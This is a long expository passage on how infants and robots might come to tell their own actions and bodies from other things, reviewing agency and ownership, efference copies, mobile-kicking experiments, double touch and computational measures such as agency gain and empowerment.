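# How an agent could come to be aware of itself: telling apart what it controls, what is its own and what other agents direct

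## The question and the terms it needs

Self-awareness is an agent's awareness of itself as itself. A man who sees his reflection in a shop window and straightens his collar has it, because he has picked out one thing from everything in the street and knows that it is the one looking. The nature of the self remains as disputed as it was in antiquity, according to the entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Psychologists who study infants, and more recently engineers who build robots, have taken up the narrower question of how an agent that begins without self-awareness could come to have it.

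A newborn or a newly switched-on robot receives one stream of sensation: light, sound, pressure on the skin and strain in its joints. Part of the stream changes because the agent moves, part comes from its own body even when the body is still, and part changes because other agents act to get what they want. Nothing in the stream marks these parts as "me", "mine" or "someone else's doing", so the agent has to tell them apart using only the stream and its own movements. The American psychologist William James (1892) observed, just before the chapter *The Self* in his textbook *Psychology: Briefer Course*, that everyone splits the universe into two halves, "me" and "not-me", but each person draws the line in a different place. That observation doesn't explain how a learner comes to draw the line at all.

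### Four things above a cot

An infant lies on its back in a cot. Four things move above it: its own hand, a rattle tied to that hand with a ribbon, a motor-driven mobile, and the hand of another person reaching in to straighten the blanket. A small robot with a camera and one jointed arm would work as an example too.

The infant engages in sensorimotor play when it waves its arm about with no outside goal and notices what the movement changes. Each time the arm goes up, the hand rises into view and the rattle sounds. A dependable link like this between what an agent does and what it then senses is called a contingency. There is no contingency between the infant's movements and the mobile, which turns at the same pace whatever the infant does. There is none with the other person's hand either, but that hand moves quite differently from the mobile. It moves toward the blanket and goes around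 a toy if one is in the way. Something is other-directed when another agent moves it in pursuit of that agent's own aims.

One can therefore ask about anything in view whether the infant controls it, whether it is part of the infant's body, and whether it is other-directed. The answer to one question does not always determine the answers to the others, and two more cases make this clearer.

| What the infant sees | Under its control? | Part of its body? | Other-directed? |
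|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hand, waving | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rattle on the ribbon | Yes | No | No |
| The motor-driven mobile | No | No | No |
| Another person's hand | No | No | Yes |
| Its own arm, numb and limp after sleep | No | Yes | No |
| Its own hand, while a parent works a mitten onto it | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The rattle is a problem for any account that defines the self as whatever the infant controls, because on a short enough ribbon it follows the arm about as closely as the hand does. But the infant also feels the hand, through touch and through proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. When the hand touches the cheek, the infant feels the contact in both, whereas it feels the rattle's touch only in the cheek. The numb arm presents the opposite problem, because an infant that judged by control alone would not count the arm as part of itself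 until the feeling came back.

Control also doesn't distinguish the mobile from the other person's hand. The infant controls neither, so a learner that sorted things by control alone would group motorised objects with people. (A parent switched the mobile's motor on, but nobody steers it from moment to moment.) People also sometimes follow an infant's lead. In *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, the developmental psychologist Philippe Rochat (2003) describes an experiment in which four- and seven-month-olds watched a screen that showed either their own live image or an adult who copied whatever they did. The infants' smiling, vocalising and looking differed between the two cases. They may have been responding to the timing or the novelty rather than to a person with aims, since no adult can copy a baby perfectly and the adult's face was new to them.

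The rattle might also be the infant's own as a possession, a thing that is someone's own because others are expected to respect the claim to it. In this sense the rattle stays the infant's even when it is across the room and the infant isn't waving it. James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), thought it difficult to draw a line between what a man calls "me" and what he calls "mine". He counted clothes, family, home and property as parts of the self, because a man feels and acts about them much as he does about his own body. English uses "own" for both the hand and the rattle, so body ownership and possession need separate names.

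### The minimal self and the reflective one

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, distinguished two ways in which a movement can seem to be one's own. The sense of agency is the sense of being the one who causes the movement, and the sense of ownership is the sense of being the one who undergoes it. Someone who reaches for a cup has both. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient has only the sense of ownership, since she knows that the arm is hers and that she did not lift it. For Gallagher, ownership covers any experience, including thoughts. Some people with schizophrenia report thoughts that another person has put into their minds, and he takes these to be cases in which the sense of agency has failed while the sense of ownership remains. Body ownership is a narrower notion that means registering a body part as one's own, whether or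 not one is moving it.

Both senses can be mistaken. Gallagher describes set-ups in which a person has no proprioception in one arm and can follow it only by sight. If the experimenter substitutes a video of someone else's arm, the person may say that he is moving his arm to the left when the arm he sees moving is not his.

De Haan and de Bruin (2010), in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, doubt that the senses of agency and ownership are separable in the way Gallagher supposes. They read his own examples as showing that the two influence each other and blend to varying degrees. If this is right, the table's yes-or-no entries are too simple to describe what an infant experiences. They would still describe the physical facts correctly, since the numb arm is part of the infant and the rattle is not.

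The minimal self consists of the sense of agency and body ownership that an agent has before it has any concept of itself. Gallagher's definition is more demanding: a consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience, with no extension in time. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) adopts the notion for its survey of infants and robots because it is perhaps the aspect of self-consciousness that is easiest to study experimentally. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some theorists reject the notion, and suggests that much research on the minimal self is really research on self-models, meaning models of the environment relative to the organism. That seems a fair description of most of the robotics research but not a very damaging one, because an agent that can model where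 its body ends has solved a good part of an infant's problem of telling its own body from everything else.

Reflective self-awareness is more demanding, because it involves thinking of oneself as one particular thing in the world that has thoughts and aims. A woman may look at an old photograph without realising that she is the girl in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* entry points out that she is then aware of something that happens to be herself, but not aware of herself as herself. A baby with a sore foot feels the pain, while an adult who describes the pain to a doctor is also thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* accordingly classes reflective self-consciousness as at least a second-order cognition. James borrowed from the philosopher Hermann Lotze the example of a trodden worm,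 which has only the simpler kind of self-awareness. The worm sets its own suffering self against the rest of the universe, yet has no clear conception of itself or of the universe. An infant with a minimal self can likewise tell its hand from the mobile, but that does not show that it can think of itself as one of the two people in the room.

Someone who is aware of himself is both the knower and the thing known. In *The Self*, James called the knower the "I" and the known the "Me", and he insisted that they were two aspects of one self, not two separate things. In the cot, the I does the sorting, and the Me is among the things sorted. Errors of identity are mostly errors about the Me. Gallagher retells Wittgenstein's point that someone who says "I think it is raining" can be wrong about the rain but hardly about who is thinking, though philosophers dispute whether inserted thoughts are an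 exception. The person watching the substituted video, by contrast, is wrong about whose arm is moving. Finding out which arm is one's own, and later which face in the mirror, is learning about the Me.

### Rochat's five levels

Rochat gave rough ages for this development. Below his five levels he put a level 0, confusion, at which a creature mistakes a mirror for more of the surrounding world, as a bird does when it flies into one.

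Level 1, differentiation, is present from birth. Newborns turn their heads towards a touch on the cheek, and Rochat and Hespos found that 24-hour-old infants did so more often when the touch came from an experimenter's finger than when it came from their own hand. Rochat infers that they already distinguish their own bodies from other things. Level 2, situation, appears at about two months, when infants begin to show a sense of where their bodies are in relation to their surroundings. Rochat and Striano gave infants a pacifier that produced sounds. Two-month-olds sucked differently when the pitch followed the pressure of their mouths than when it varied at random, but newborns did not. At four to six months, whether infants reach for a distant object depends on how well they can sit up.

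Rochat calls these early levels implicit because they show only in what the infant perceives and does. The explicit levels begin at about 18 months with level 3, identification, when a child treats the face in the mirror as its own. Researchers test for this with the mark test, in which they secretly mark the child's face and watch whether the child reaches for its own face when placed before a mirror. At level 4, permanence, which comes at about three years, the child's sense of self extends over time, to photographs and recordings. Children do not reach this level easily. Rochat quotes a three-year-old who saw herself on a television with a sticker on her forehead, gave her own name, and then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?"

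Children reach Level 5, which Rochat calls self-consciousness or "meta" self-awareness, at four to five years, when they can consider how they appear in other people's minds. He links it to success on the false-belief task, which tests whether a child expects someone to act on a belief that the child knows is wrong. Suppose the visitor leaves the rattle in the cot and goes out, and a parent then moves it to a drawer. A child who understands the visitor's mistake will expect her to look in the cot. Rochat argues that such a child must also understand that the correct belief is the child's own.

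Levels 1 and 2 correspond roughly to the minimal self and levels 3 to 5 to reflective self-awareness, but the scheme is less tidy than the numbering suggests. Children show embarrassment in front of mirrors by about two, which seems to require some idea of how they look to others, and Rochat concedes that how this embarrassment relates to level 5 remains largely a mystery. He cites critics who doubt that recognising oneself in a mirror is a thorough measure of self-awareness. He also admits that the model leaves out the social side, a large omission given his own view that children build self-awareness together with other people. Nobody leaves the lower levels permanently, since even an adult may be frightened for a moment by his own reflection, as if it were a stranger.

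### Infants, robots and feelings

Like an infant, a robot that works among people has to tell its own arm from theirs. Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) argue in *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* that the processes by which robots learn motor skills (exploring, building a representation of the body and predicting the effects of movements) are also the foundation for an artificial self. They take these ideas largely from research on infants. Researchers can log everything a robot senses and predicts, whereas with an infant they have to infer this from sucking, looking and reaching.

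Georgie and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that learned a forward model by moving its arm about. A forward model predicts what an agent will sense after a given movement command. The model's errors were larger when a person performed actions in front of the robot than when the robot watched only its own arm making the same movements. The size of the error therefore reflected the difference between the robot's own actions and someone else's, which shows that such a mechanism can provide one part of self-awareness. Only experiments on infants can show whether they use it.

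None of this settles whether the agent has feelings. In a later paper, *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*, Gallagher relates the minimal self to sentience and to the felt quality of experience, which a robot may lack. The roboticist Jun Tani built a machine whose predictions sometimes clash with its sensory input, and he wrote that the "self" becomes aware during these unsteady phases. Georgie and colleagues think such statements are open to criticism, because the only available judgement is the experimenter's interpretation of the machine's internal states. Hafner and colleagues hold that researchers are far from establishing whether artificial agents can ever have subjective experiences. Infants cannot report their experiences either. The sense of agency in infants and robots is therefore best understood as registering that an event was one's own doing, which leaves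 open whether the registering feels like anything.

There are six groups of proposals for how an agent could tell apart the four things above the cot and eventually think of itself as one of the agents there. Some are competing explanations, while others address different parts of the problem and could be true together.

- The self is what the agent controls, and the agent finds it by learning which sensations follow from its own movements.
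- The self is first of all a body, which the agent finds where what it feels and what it sees coincide, even when it is not moving.
- An agent knows its own case first and understands other people by likening what they do to what it does itself.
- Agents give themselves away by how they behave, for instance by making for a goal and going round obstacles, so a learner can recognise them without using itself as the model.
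- An agent learns what it is from other people, through the ways in which they respond to it, address it and treat it.
- Reflective self-awareness arrives only when the agent sees itself and others as the same kind of thing, and itself as one of them.

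## The self as what the agent controls

On the simplest account of how an agent finds itself, the self is whatever responds to the agent's commands. An infant may know nothing about bodies, but it issues the commands that move its arm, and that is enough to begin with. To learn what responds, it needs only a record of what it did and what it sensed next, without a picture of a hand or any idea that other people exist.

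Animals faced the same problem long before there were human infants. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, borrows the example of a crawling worm. Crawling stimulates receptors all over the worm's skin, and a touch there would ordinarily make it draw back, yet it keeps crawling. Its nervous system evidently discounts touches that its own movement causes. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, use the word reafference for any effect that an animal's own actions have on its senses, and exafference for the effects of outside events. They argue that reafference is useful to an animal as well as a nuisance, because the animal can predict the effects of what it does. They make it the basis of a "body-self", a form of organisation that lets an animal sense and act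 as a single unit and that is older than complex brains. A jellyfish might have a body-self without being aware of anything. But if they are right, human infants inherit the beginnings of the ability to tell reafference from exafference.

### From a command to its attribution

The classic mechanism comes from von Holst and Mittelstaedt's *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("the reafference principle", 1950). As Vallortigara recounts, they turned a fly's head upside down and held it there with wax. The fly then moved in circles, clockwise or anticlockwise apparently at random, although in the dark it moved almost normally. When a fly turns right, the scene slides left across its eyes. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt supposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of the command to turn and uses it to cancel the expected slide, so that the fly doesn't react to its own turn as if something had pushed it. With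 the head upside down, the scene slides the wrong way, so the copy adds to the slide instead of cancelling it, and the fly responds by turning further in the same direction.

Applied to the infant's arm, and with a forward model added, the mechanism works like this:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles that raise the arm.
2. A copy of the command, known as the efference copy or corollary discharge, goes to the parts of the brain that handle sensation.
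3. The forward model turns the copy into a prediction of what the infant will sense, such as strain at the shoulder and a hand rising into view.
4. The brain compares the prediction with the sensations that arrive.
5. Where they match, the infant registers the change as its own doing, and it puts down whatever is left over to something else.

The agent needs a forward model because it can't directly compare a muscle command with a sight or a touch. The model translates the command into the sensations it should produce, which the agent can compare with what it senses. The humanoid robot whose prediction errors grew when a person moved in front of it relied on this kind of comparison, and so have robots that pick out their own reflections in mirrors.

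The best-known human evidence concerns tickling. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999), volunteers moved the arm of one robot with the left hand while a second robot reproduced the movement as a touch on the right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch from a robot they did not control. When the experimenters delayed the touch or made its path differ from the hand's, the volunteers rated it as more tickly, and larger changes produced higher ratings. The researchers proposed that the tickliness of a self-produced touch is proportional to the error between the sensation the forward model predicts and the actual sensation. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000), by the same three researchers, reviews the evidence for this. A member of the London group wrote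 in Scientific American that the cerebellum supplies the prediction, and that two brain areas involved in touch and pleasure are less active when people tickle themselves than when someone else tickles them.

These results support steps 3 and 4 well but step 5 less directly, because the volunteers rated how a touch felt and already knew who was producing it. Clinical cases bear on the attribution itself. Vallortigara describes a proposal, first made by the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg, that a fault in this mechanism underlies some symptoms of schizophrenia. A person whose brain failed to predict the results of his own movements might feel that an outside force was moving him. This explanation of the symptoms remains a hypothesis, but the account would lead one to expect this kind of error.

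The scheme as listed has a gap, though. If the infant claimed every event that it predicted well as its own doing, it would claim the motor-driven mobile above the cot, which is very easy to predict because it turns at a steady pace. The infant also has to find out whether knowing its own command improved the prediction, by comparing a prediction made with the copy of the command to one made without it.

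### What drives the play

A newborn can hardly have a good forward model of its arm, and the only way to get one is to move the arm and see what happens. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched his own three children closely, described how infants do this. An infant happens on a movement with an interesting result and repeats it. Piaget called these repetitions circular reactions. The earliest ones involve the infant's own body, as when it gets its thumb into its mouth and then tries to do it again. Some months later the infant repeats movements for their effects on other things, such as kicks that shake a doll hanging over the cot. In the second year it varies the movement on purpose, dropping a toy from different heights to see how it falls.

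Piaget's description doesn't give an engineer a rule for what a robot should repeat and when it should stop. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed rewarding the robot for learning progress, meaning the rate at which its prediction errors are falling. The robot then moves on from both what it has mastered and what it can't learn, because its predictions are no longer improving. A robot that sought out whatever it predicted worst would keep watching a screen of static, which nobody can learn to predict, while one that sought out whatever it predicted best would lie still in the dark.

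In their playground experiment they put a small robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could swat. Nobody rewarded it for either. The robot began by moving haphazardly, then practised single movements regardless of what was in front of it, and only later aimed its bites at the toy it could bite and its swats at the other. This order resembles Piaget's, from movements for their own sake to movements for their effects. The resemblance shows that the rule could produce the sequence in infants, though another rule might too. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) cite more direct evidence in *Infants in Control*, from research on information seeking in which infants maximised their learning progress by updating their predictions about where to find information.

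### Measuring control in the cot

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, calls the difference between the two predictions' errors agency gain. It is the error of a predictor that doesn't know the agent's own action, minus the error of an otherwise identical predictor that does. The invented figures below show how the measure would treat the four things above the cot.

| What the infant watches | Error without knowing its own action | Error knowing it | Agency gain |
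|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hand | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The rattle on the ribbon | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The motor-driven mobile | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Another person's hand | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An infant that ignores its own movements can predict the mobile more easily than the other three, but the mobile's agency gain is zero because the infant's movements don't affect it. The other person's hand has a small gain because people sometimes reach in when an infant waves its arms.

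The gains run from 0.9 down to zero without a break, and nothing in them marks where the infant ends. A cut-off of 0.5 would make the rattle part of the self. A cut-off of 0.7 would exclude the rattle, but a shorter ribbon would bring it back in. A cut-off of 0.05 would include the other person's hand. Tickling also varies by degrees. A touch becomes steadily more tickly as the delay grows, without switching at some point from one's own to someone else's. The measure therefore shows how much the infant controls each thing, but any boundary around the self has to be based on something else.

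Suppose learning progress drives an infant's choice of what to play with. By the same numbers, the infant can remove 0.9 of its error about the hand and 0.6 of its error about the rattle, but it can learn nothing further about the mobile by waving. If it also learns about the hand faster, it should play with its hand until its errors about the hand stop falling, then move on to the rattle.

Empowerment is an older measure, which Daniel Polani and colleagues introduced in 2005, as Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, note. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later sensations. In symbols,

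E = max I(A; S),

where A is the action, S is the later sensation, I is the information that one gives about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent might distribute its choices among its possible actions. Suppose an infant can make four different arm movements and can tell the four results apart. Its empowerment is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the only result it can sense is whether a rattle sounds, its empowerment is at most 1 bit, however many movements it can make. If someone wraps it tightly in a blanket, its empowerment is close to zero.

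Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whereas agency gain depends on what it actually does. An infant that always held its arm in the same position would have no agency gain for the hand, because a predictor without access to the infant's commands could learn the hand's fixed position. The infant would still be empowered, since it could move the arm at any time. Neither measure depends on appearance or location, or requires the agent to have any concept of itself.

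### Agents that find themselves on a screen

Researchers have applied the idea to video games, where a program has to discover which of the moving things on the screen it controls. In 2012 Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling built programs that played Atari games and learned which parts of the screen responded to their actions. In 2019 Jongwook Choi and colleagues trained a network to infer from successive frames which action the player had just taken. To do this, the network had to attend to the part of the screen that the action changed, usually the player's own character, and the game-playing program used that location to guide its exploration.

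A recent successor is MARTI-5, the program that Pivovarov and Shumsky describe. It doesn't know at the start which part of its input represents itself. It takes the tenth of its inputs that change most and treats each as a candidate. For each candidate it then estimates how much the last action improves the prediction of the next value:

log₂ [ P(next value, given last value and last action) / P(next value, given last value) ]

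If knowing the action doubles the probability, the result is 1 bit. After some thousands of steps, the program keeps only the candidates that average at least 1 bit. In the tennis-like game Pong, it keeps the position of its own paddle but not the opponent's. The program then selects a target situation on the screen and an action that would bring its own paddle to the right place. Pivovarov and Shumsky report that it learned to play Pong and Breakout.

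The formula is agency gain with probabilities in place of errors, so it also yields a gradient. The program gets a boundary only because its designers set the cut-off at 1 bit. They justify this by arguing that one's own body is the most predictable part of the world and therefore the most controllable. The motor-driven mobile is a counterexample to that principle, but not to the test itself, which measures how much the action helps prediction. MARTI-5 also has an easier task than an infant, because it receives the state of the game as a ready-made list of numbers in which the paddle already has its own place. Pivovarov and Shumsky don't claim that MARTI-5 is self-aware, since they hold that separating the self from the world is necessary but not sufficient for self-awareness.

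### Kicking at a mobile

The standard test of whether infants detect their own control is a modified version of the rattle on the ribbon. An experimenter ties a ribbon from an infant's foot to a mobile, so that the mobile moves when the foot does. Infants a few months old usually start to kick more, and researchers have traditionally counted a rise to one and a half times the earlier rate as proof that the infant has detected the connection. But an infant might also kick more simply because moving mobiles are exciting.

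In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) separated these possibilities by filming 16 infants of three to four months with motion-capture cameras. At first the mobile hung still. Then an experimenter moved it, taking care not to match the infant's movements. Next, for up to six minutes, a ribbon linked one of the infant's feet to a sensor, and bigger kicks made the mobile turn faster. Finally, the experimenter undid the ribbon and the mobile was still again.

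The infants moved their feet 34% less when the experimenter ran the mobile than when it hung still, so seeing the mobile move did not excite them into kicking. With the ribbon attached, their foot movement rose from about 6.4 metres in the first minute to 10.1 metres in their most active minute. They kept moving at 10.3 metres per minute after the experimenter undid the ribbon, which Sloan and colleagues take as a sign that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to make it respond again.

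The pauses also mattered. With the ribbon on, the infants typically moved for about three seconds and then held still for a little over two. Sloan and colleagues point out that an infant that never stopped kicking could not rule out that something else was driving the mobile. The infant needs to see the mobile stop when its foot stops, as well as move when its foot moves. For the same reason, an infant that never varied its movements would have no agency gain.

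Some infants increased their kicking abruptly and others gradually. One boy almost doubled his rate about a minute and a half after the ribbon went on, while a girl who met the same criterion was still slowly speeding up after six minutes. Sloan and colleagues treat the abrupt cases as moments of discovery and describe the emergence of "conscious agency". Their recordings show when the kicking changed, but they are interpreting when they say that the infant consciously realised something at that moment. The study also had no separate group of infants for whom the mobile kept moving independently, so some of the rise could be growing restlessness.

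Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, describe a study by Hama Watanabe and colleagues in which three-month-olds moved their arms more when their own movements drove the mobile and less when another person moved it. Two-month-olds moved more in both cases. Between two and three months, infants seem to become able to treat the two kinds of event differently.

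Fujihira and Taga reproduced this difference with a handful of equations. In their model the arm swings, the mobile swings, and a variable v, standing for the cortex, speeds the arm up or slows it down according to whether the two swing in time. By itself v would follow

τ · dv/dt = bv − v³.

When b is negative, v always settles at zero, so the arm's response doesn't depend on who is moving the mobile. When b is positive, zero is unstable and v settles at either +√b or −√b. Whether the arm and mobile match determines which value v reaches, and so whether the arm speeds up or slows down. With b set to −5, the model behaved like two-month-olds, and with b set to 15, it behaved like three-month-olds. Fujihira and Taga chose these values because they fitted the infants' behaviour, so the model shows that a very simple comparison would be enough to produce that behaviour, but not that infants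 make the comparison this way.

The effect has often been hard to find in laboratories. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, note that most of the successful studies took place in infants' homes. Some laboratory studies excluded up to 74% of their infants, many of whom cried, sucked their fingers or grew drowsy. The same group had earlier tested 104 infants with a cartoon face that moved on a screen when they moved one arm, and had found only weak signs that the infants noticed the connection.

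For the new version, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues put a bracelet on each of the infants' wrists. A sharp movement of one arm made both bracelets light up and play a few notes, while a control group saw and heard the same things at times unrelated to their movements. This time the 20 infants who controlled the bracelets clearly moved their arms more than the 17 who did not, and they moved the arm that worked the bracelets more than the other arm. It probably helped that the lights and sounds came from the moving arm, but the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change made the difference. They also had to exclude 23 of the 60 infants recruited. Still, the clear effect makes the weak results from earlier laboratories look more like a fault in the method than evidence that infants are insensitive to contingency, although the most robust effects may be limited to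 events on or near the body.

A more serious objection is that an infant could respond to a contingency without registering that it was the cause. Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues made this point in 2018 with a simulated baby that repeated whatever movements were followed by a reward. According to Fujihira and Taga, it came to move the limb connected to the mobile more, as real infants do, although nothing in it represented its movements as causing the mobile's. More kicking therefore doesn't prove that an infant has a sense of agency. The simulated baby differed from real infants only in showing no sudden burst of movement when the experimenters disconnected the mobile, whereas infants in an earlier study had.

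Researchers disagree about why infants kick more after the ribbon comes off. Sloan and colleagues interpret the kicking as an attempt to restore a lost connection. Bednarski and colleagues think the infants may just be frustrated that something enjoyable has stopped, and they cite a study in which the extra kicking was not specific to the leg that had worked the mobile. An infant testing its control ought to use that leg. Fujihira and Taga mention recordings of three-month-olds' brain activity that showed a response typical of violated expectations when the mobile stopped responding to their kicks. But an infant can expect the mobile to move after a kick without registering that it is causing the movement, much as people expect thunder after lightning. This evidence indicates that three-month-olds learn what follows from their movements, but it leaves open whether they also register themselves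 as the cause.

### Looking and steering

In 1985 the psychologists Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson asked whether infants can recognise the results of their own movements by sight alone. They showed five-month-olds two videos side by side, one a live view of the infant's own legs and the other of another infant's legs. The infants looked longer at the other infant's legs, even when they could not see their own legs directly, so they must have noticed which video moved with them. Three-month-olds as a group showed no such preference.

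This is good evidence that infants detect the match, but it doesn't show whether they match the live picture to their commands or to what they feel. An infant that kicks both commands its legs and feels them move, and the picture agrees equally well with the copy of the command and with proprioception. An infant that ignored its commands and went only by what it felt could have done just as well. Isolating control requires a task in which the infant has to steer.

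Bednarski and colleagues devised a task that uses the eyes, which infants can direct with some skill well before their hands. They tested 45 infants aged six to ten months. For five seconds, each infant saw a picture with an object in each of two opposite corners, such as a ball and a spinning top. A plain blue or pink surface then covered the picture, and wherever the infant looked, a small square of the surface disappeared. The corners with the objects changed from trial to trial, so enjoying the effect of looking around would not by itself lead the infant to look in the right places. After a while, the surface stopped responding without warning.

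Bednarski and colleagues scored looking from −1, when an infant looked only at the corners without objects, to 1, when it looked only at the corners with them. The average was 0.28 while the picture was visible and 0.19 while the infants were uncovering it. During the uncovering phase, it rose from 0.15 in the first half to 0.22 in the second, as one would expect if infants were learning what their gaze could do. But by the second half, parts of the objects were often visible, and these may have attracted the infants' eyes. For the phase when the surface no longer responded, they left out all looks at parts of objects that were already showing, and the average was still 0.19.

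The infants therefore kept looking at covered places where there was something to find. They may not have been trying to uncover it, since people also look towards the place where they remember seeing something, and there was no comparison group whose gaze uncovered nothing. The score after the surface stopped responding increased with age, which could reflect better control, better memory or both. Bednarski and colleagues say that they tested whether infants have control, not whether infants perceive themselves as having it. Moving the eyes also changes everything in view, and people don't count everything in view as part of themselves. Even so, the experiment improves on the mobile because it requires infants to adapt their actions to a changing situation rather than simply kick more.

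### Using an action and representing it

The simulated baby raises the possibility that an agent could use its own actions well without anything in it that amounts to "I am acting". Ye examined this directly in a small artificial network. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, the network's world is very simple, and most results come from one run of each experiment, so the numbers are better read as an example of what can happen than as a general law of learning.

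The network has 192 units and is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from each moment to the next. Its world is four wavering, noisy signals, and its task is to predict their next values. At first the network could only predict the signals. Ye then let its internal state produce an action that pushed one of them up or down. A control network received pushes of the same size and rhythm, but unrelated to its own state. When Ye cut off the pushes, the acting network got back to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy and the control to 57.2%. Ye takes this as a sign that the acting network had implicitly separated the changes it caused from the others.

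Ye next tested whether the network's internal state showed that it had just acted. Even after Ye trained the network directly to mark the 50 steps after each burst of action, a simple readout of its internal state recognised only 12.3% of those steps. Making the action stronger added 1.9 percentage points. The network could allow for its own actions in its predictions yet hold no readable record of having acted, which Ye calls the encoding gap.

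A single extra input raised the figure to 56.5%. The input was a running trace of how strongly the network had been acting, updated at each step by

trace now = 0.95 × previous trace + 0.05 × size of the current action.

Ye calls this trace proprioception, which seems generous because it contains nothing about the position of a limb. It is closer to an efference copy that fades gradually after each burst, and it gives the network most of the answer to the test. The network's failure without the trace is the more interesting result. A system can predict the effects of its actions and still need a separate signal that it has been acting.

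In another experiment Ye trained both kinds of network to represent whether they were acting at that moment, and each was right more than 90% of the time. Ye then removed the training signal, froze the networks' connections and ran them for 5,000 more steps. The network whose actions came from its own state kept an accuracy of 94.9%, while the control network fell to 53.9%, close to guessing. Ye concludes that a system sustains a representation of itself only where it is useful for prediction, which would explain why an agent has one at all. But with their connections frozen, the networks could not have learned to keep a useful representation and lose a useless one. The difference must come from what they had already learned and from the signals running through them. The result also holds only for whether a network is acting now, which can partly be read from the current signal. When Ye removed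 the training signal for having acted recently, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

Ye also found that the network did best when it first learned to perceive while acting at random, and only later learned to choose its actions. A network that learns both at once has to predict a world that its own changing behaviour keeps altering. This order would fit with how infants move aimlessly for months before they reach for things. However, the advantage was small (66.3% recognition of recent action against 60.5% for the best alternative) and is based on single runs.

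Another result is more secure because Ye repeated it over five runs. When Ye trained the network to maximize its agency gain, it settled on a constant action, which left no variation for the action to explain, so the gain vanished. The gain stayed high when the network instead tried out a few candidate actions at each step and chose the one on which its two predictors disagreed most. An agent may therefore learn what it controls better through something like play, trying different actions and watching where its predictions differ, than through a drive to exert control.

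The network failed most clearly at detecting other agents. When Ye let a second agent act on the same signal, the network detected fewer than 3% of the moments when that agent had just acted. It could distinguish its own effects from those with another cause, but it could not identify the other cause. Ye attributes this to both agents' effects arriving through a single channel, mixed together and partly obscured by noise.

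## The self as the body that is felt and seen together

An infant could find its body by noticing which movements it both sees and feels. When a parent bends the infant's wrist to put on a mitten, the infant feels the wrist bend and sees it bend at the same moment and by the same amount. It can see a mobile turn, but it never feels the mobile turn. The infant could use this difference even while lying passive, before it knew what it controlled. If it identified its body only by what it controls, it could not clearly tell its hand from a rattle, and it would lose track of its hand whenever a parent put a mitten on it.

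This account covers an arm that is merely limp, since the infant feels someone lift it. A numb arm remains a problem because the infant feels nothing there to match with what it sees.

### Double touch

An infant can learn the extent of its body through touch, without sight. When it touches its own face, it feels one sensation in the hand and another in the cheek, which psychologists call double touch. It feels only one of the two when a visitor strokes its cheek or its hand lands on the blanket. An infant that learned which touches come in pairs would know which surfaces belong to it. It would feel the same pair even if a parent, rather than the infant itself, lifted its hand to its cheek.

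Infants have plenty of opportunity to learn this. DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues (2018), in *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment*, followed four infants weekly from three weeks of age until they could control their heads. In most five-minute sessions, the infants made up to 200 contacts with their own bodies or the floor. This opportunity begins before birth. According to Fagard, Esseily and colleagues (2018), in *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, infants touch themselves shortly after birth much as they did just before it, except that they touch the mouth more and the knee less. A newborn that responds to double touch may therefore have learned about it in the womb.

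The best-known evidence that newborns respond to the difference between their own touch and someone else's is that they turn more often towards an experimenter's finger than towards their own hand. In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) waited for infants to bring a hand to their own cheek, then compared how much they rooted to each kind of touch. Rooting means turning the head towards the touch with the mouth open and the tongue working. The study had only five newborns, and eleven four-week-olds rooted more to their own hands instead. Rochat and Hespos count both patterns as signs that infants can tell the two touches apart, and they relate the reversal to what infants have learned by four weeks and to their new goals.

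The infants in this experiment moved their own hands, so the experiment can't separate the effect of double touch from the effect of control. A newborn might have discounted the touch of its own hand because it had a copy of the command that moved the hand, for the same reason that adults can't tickle themselves.

Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, came closer to separating the two, although this wasn't their aim. They tested 27 infants born nine or ten weeks early on average, who were about a month old. A paediatrician either touched the corner of the infant's mouth with a fingertip or guided the infant's hand to the same spot and slid it out along the cheek. The infants opened their mouths or put out their tongues 35.7% of the time with their own hands and 24.9% of the time with the paediatrician's finger. The researchers had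 predicted the reverse, and they noted that the result resembles that of the four-week-olds in 1997.

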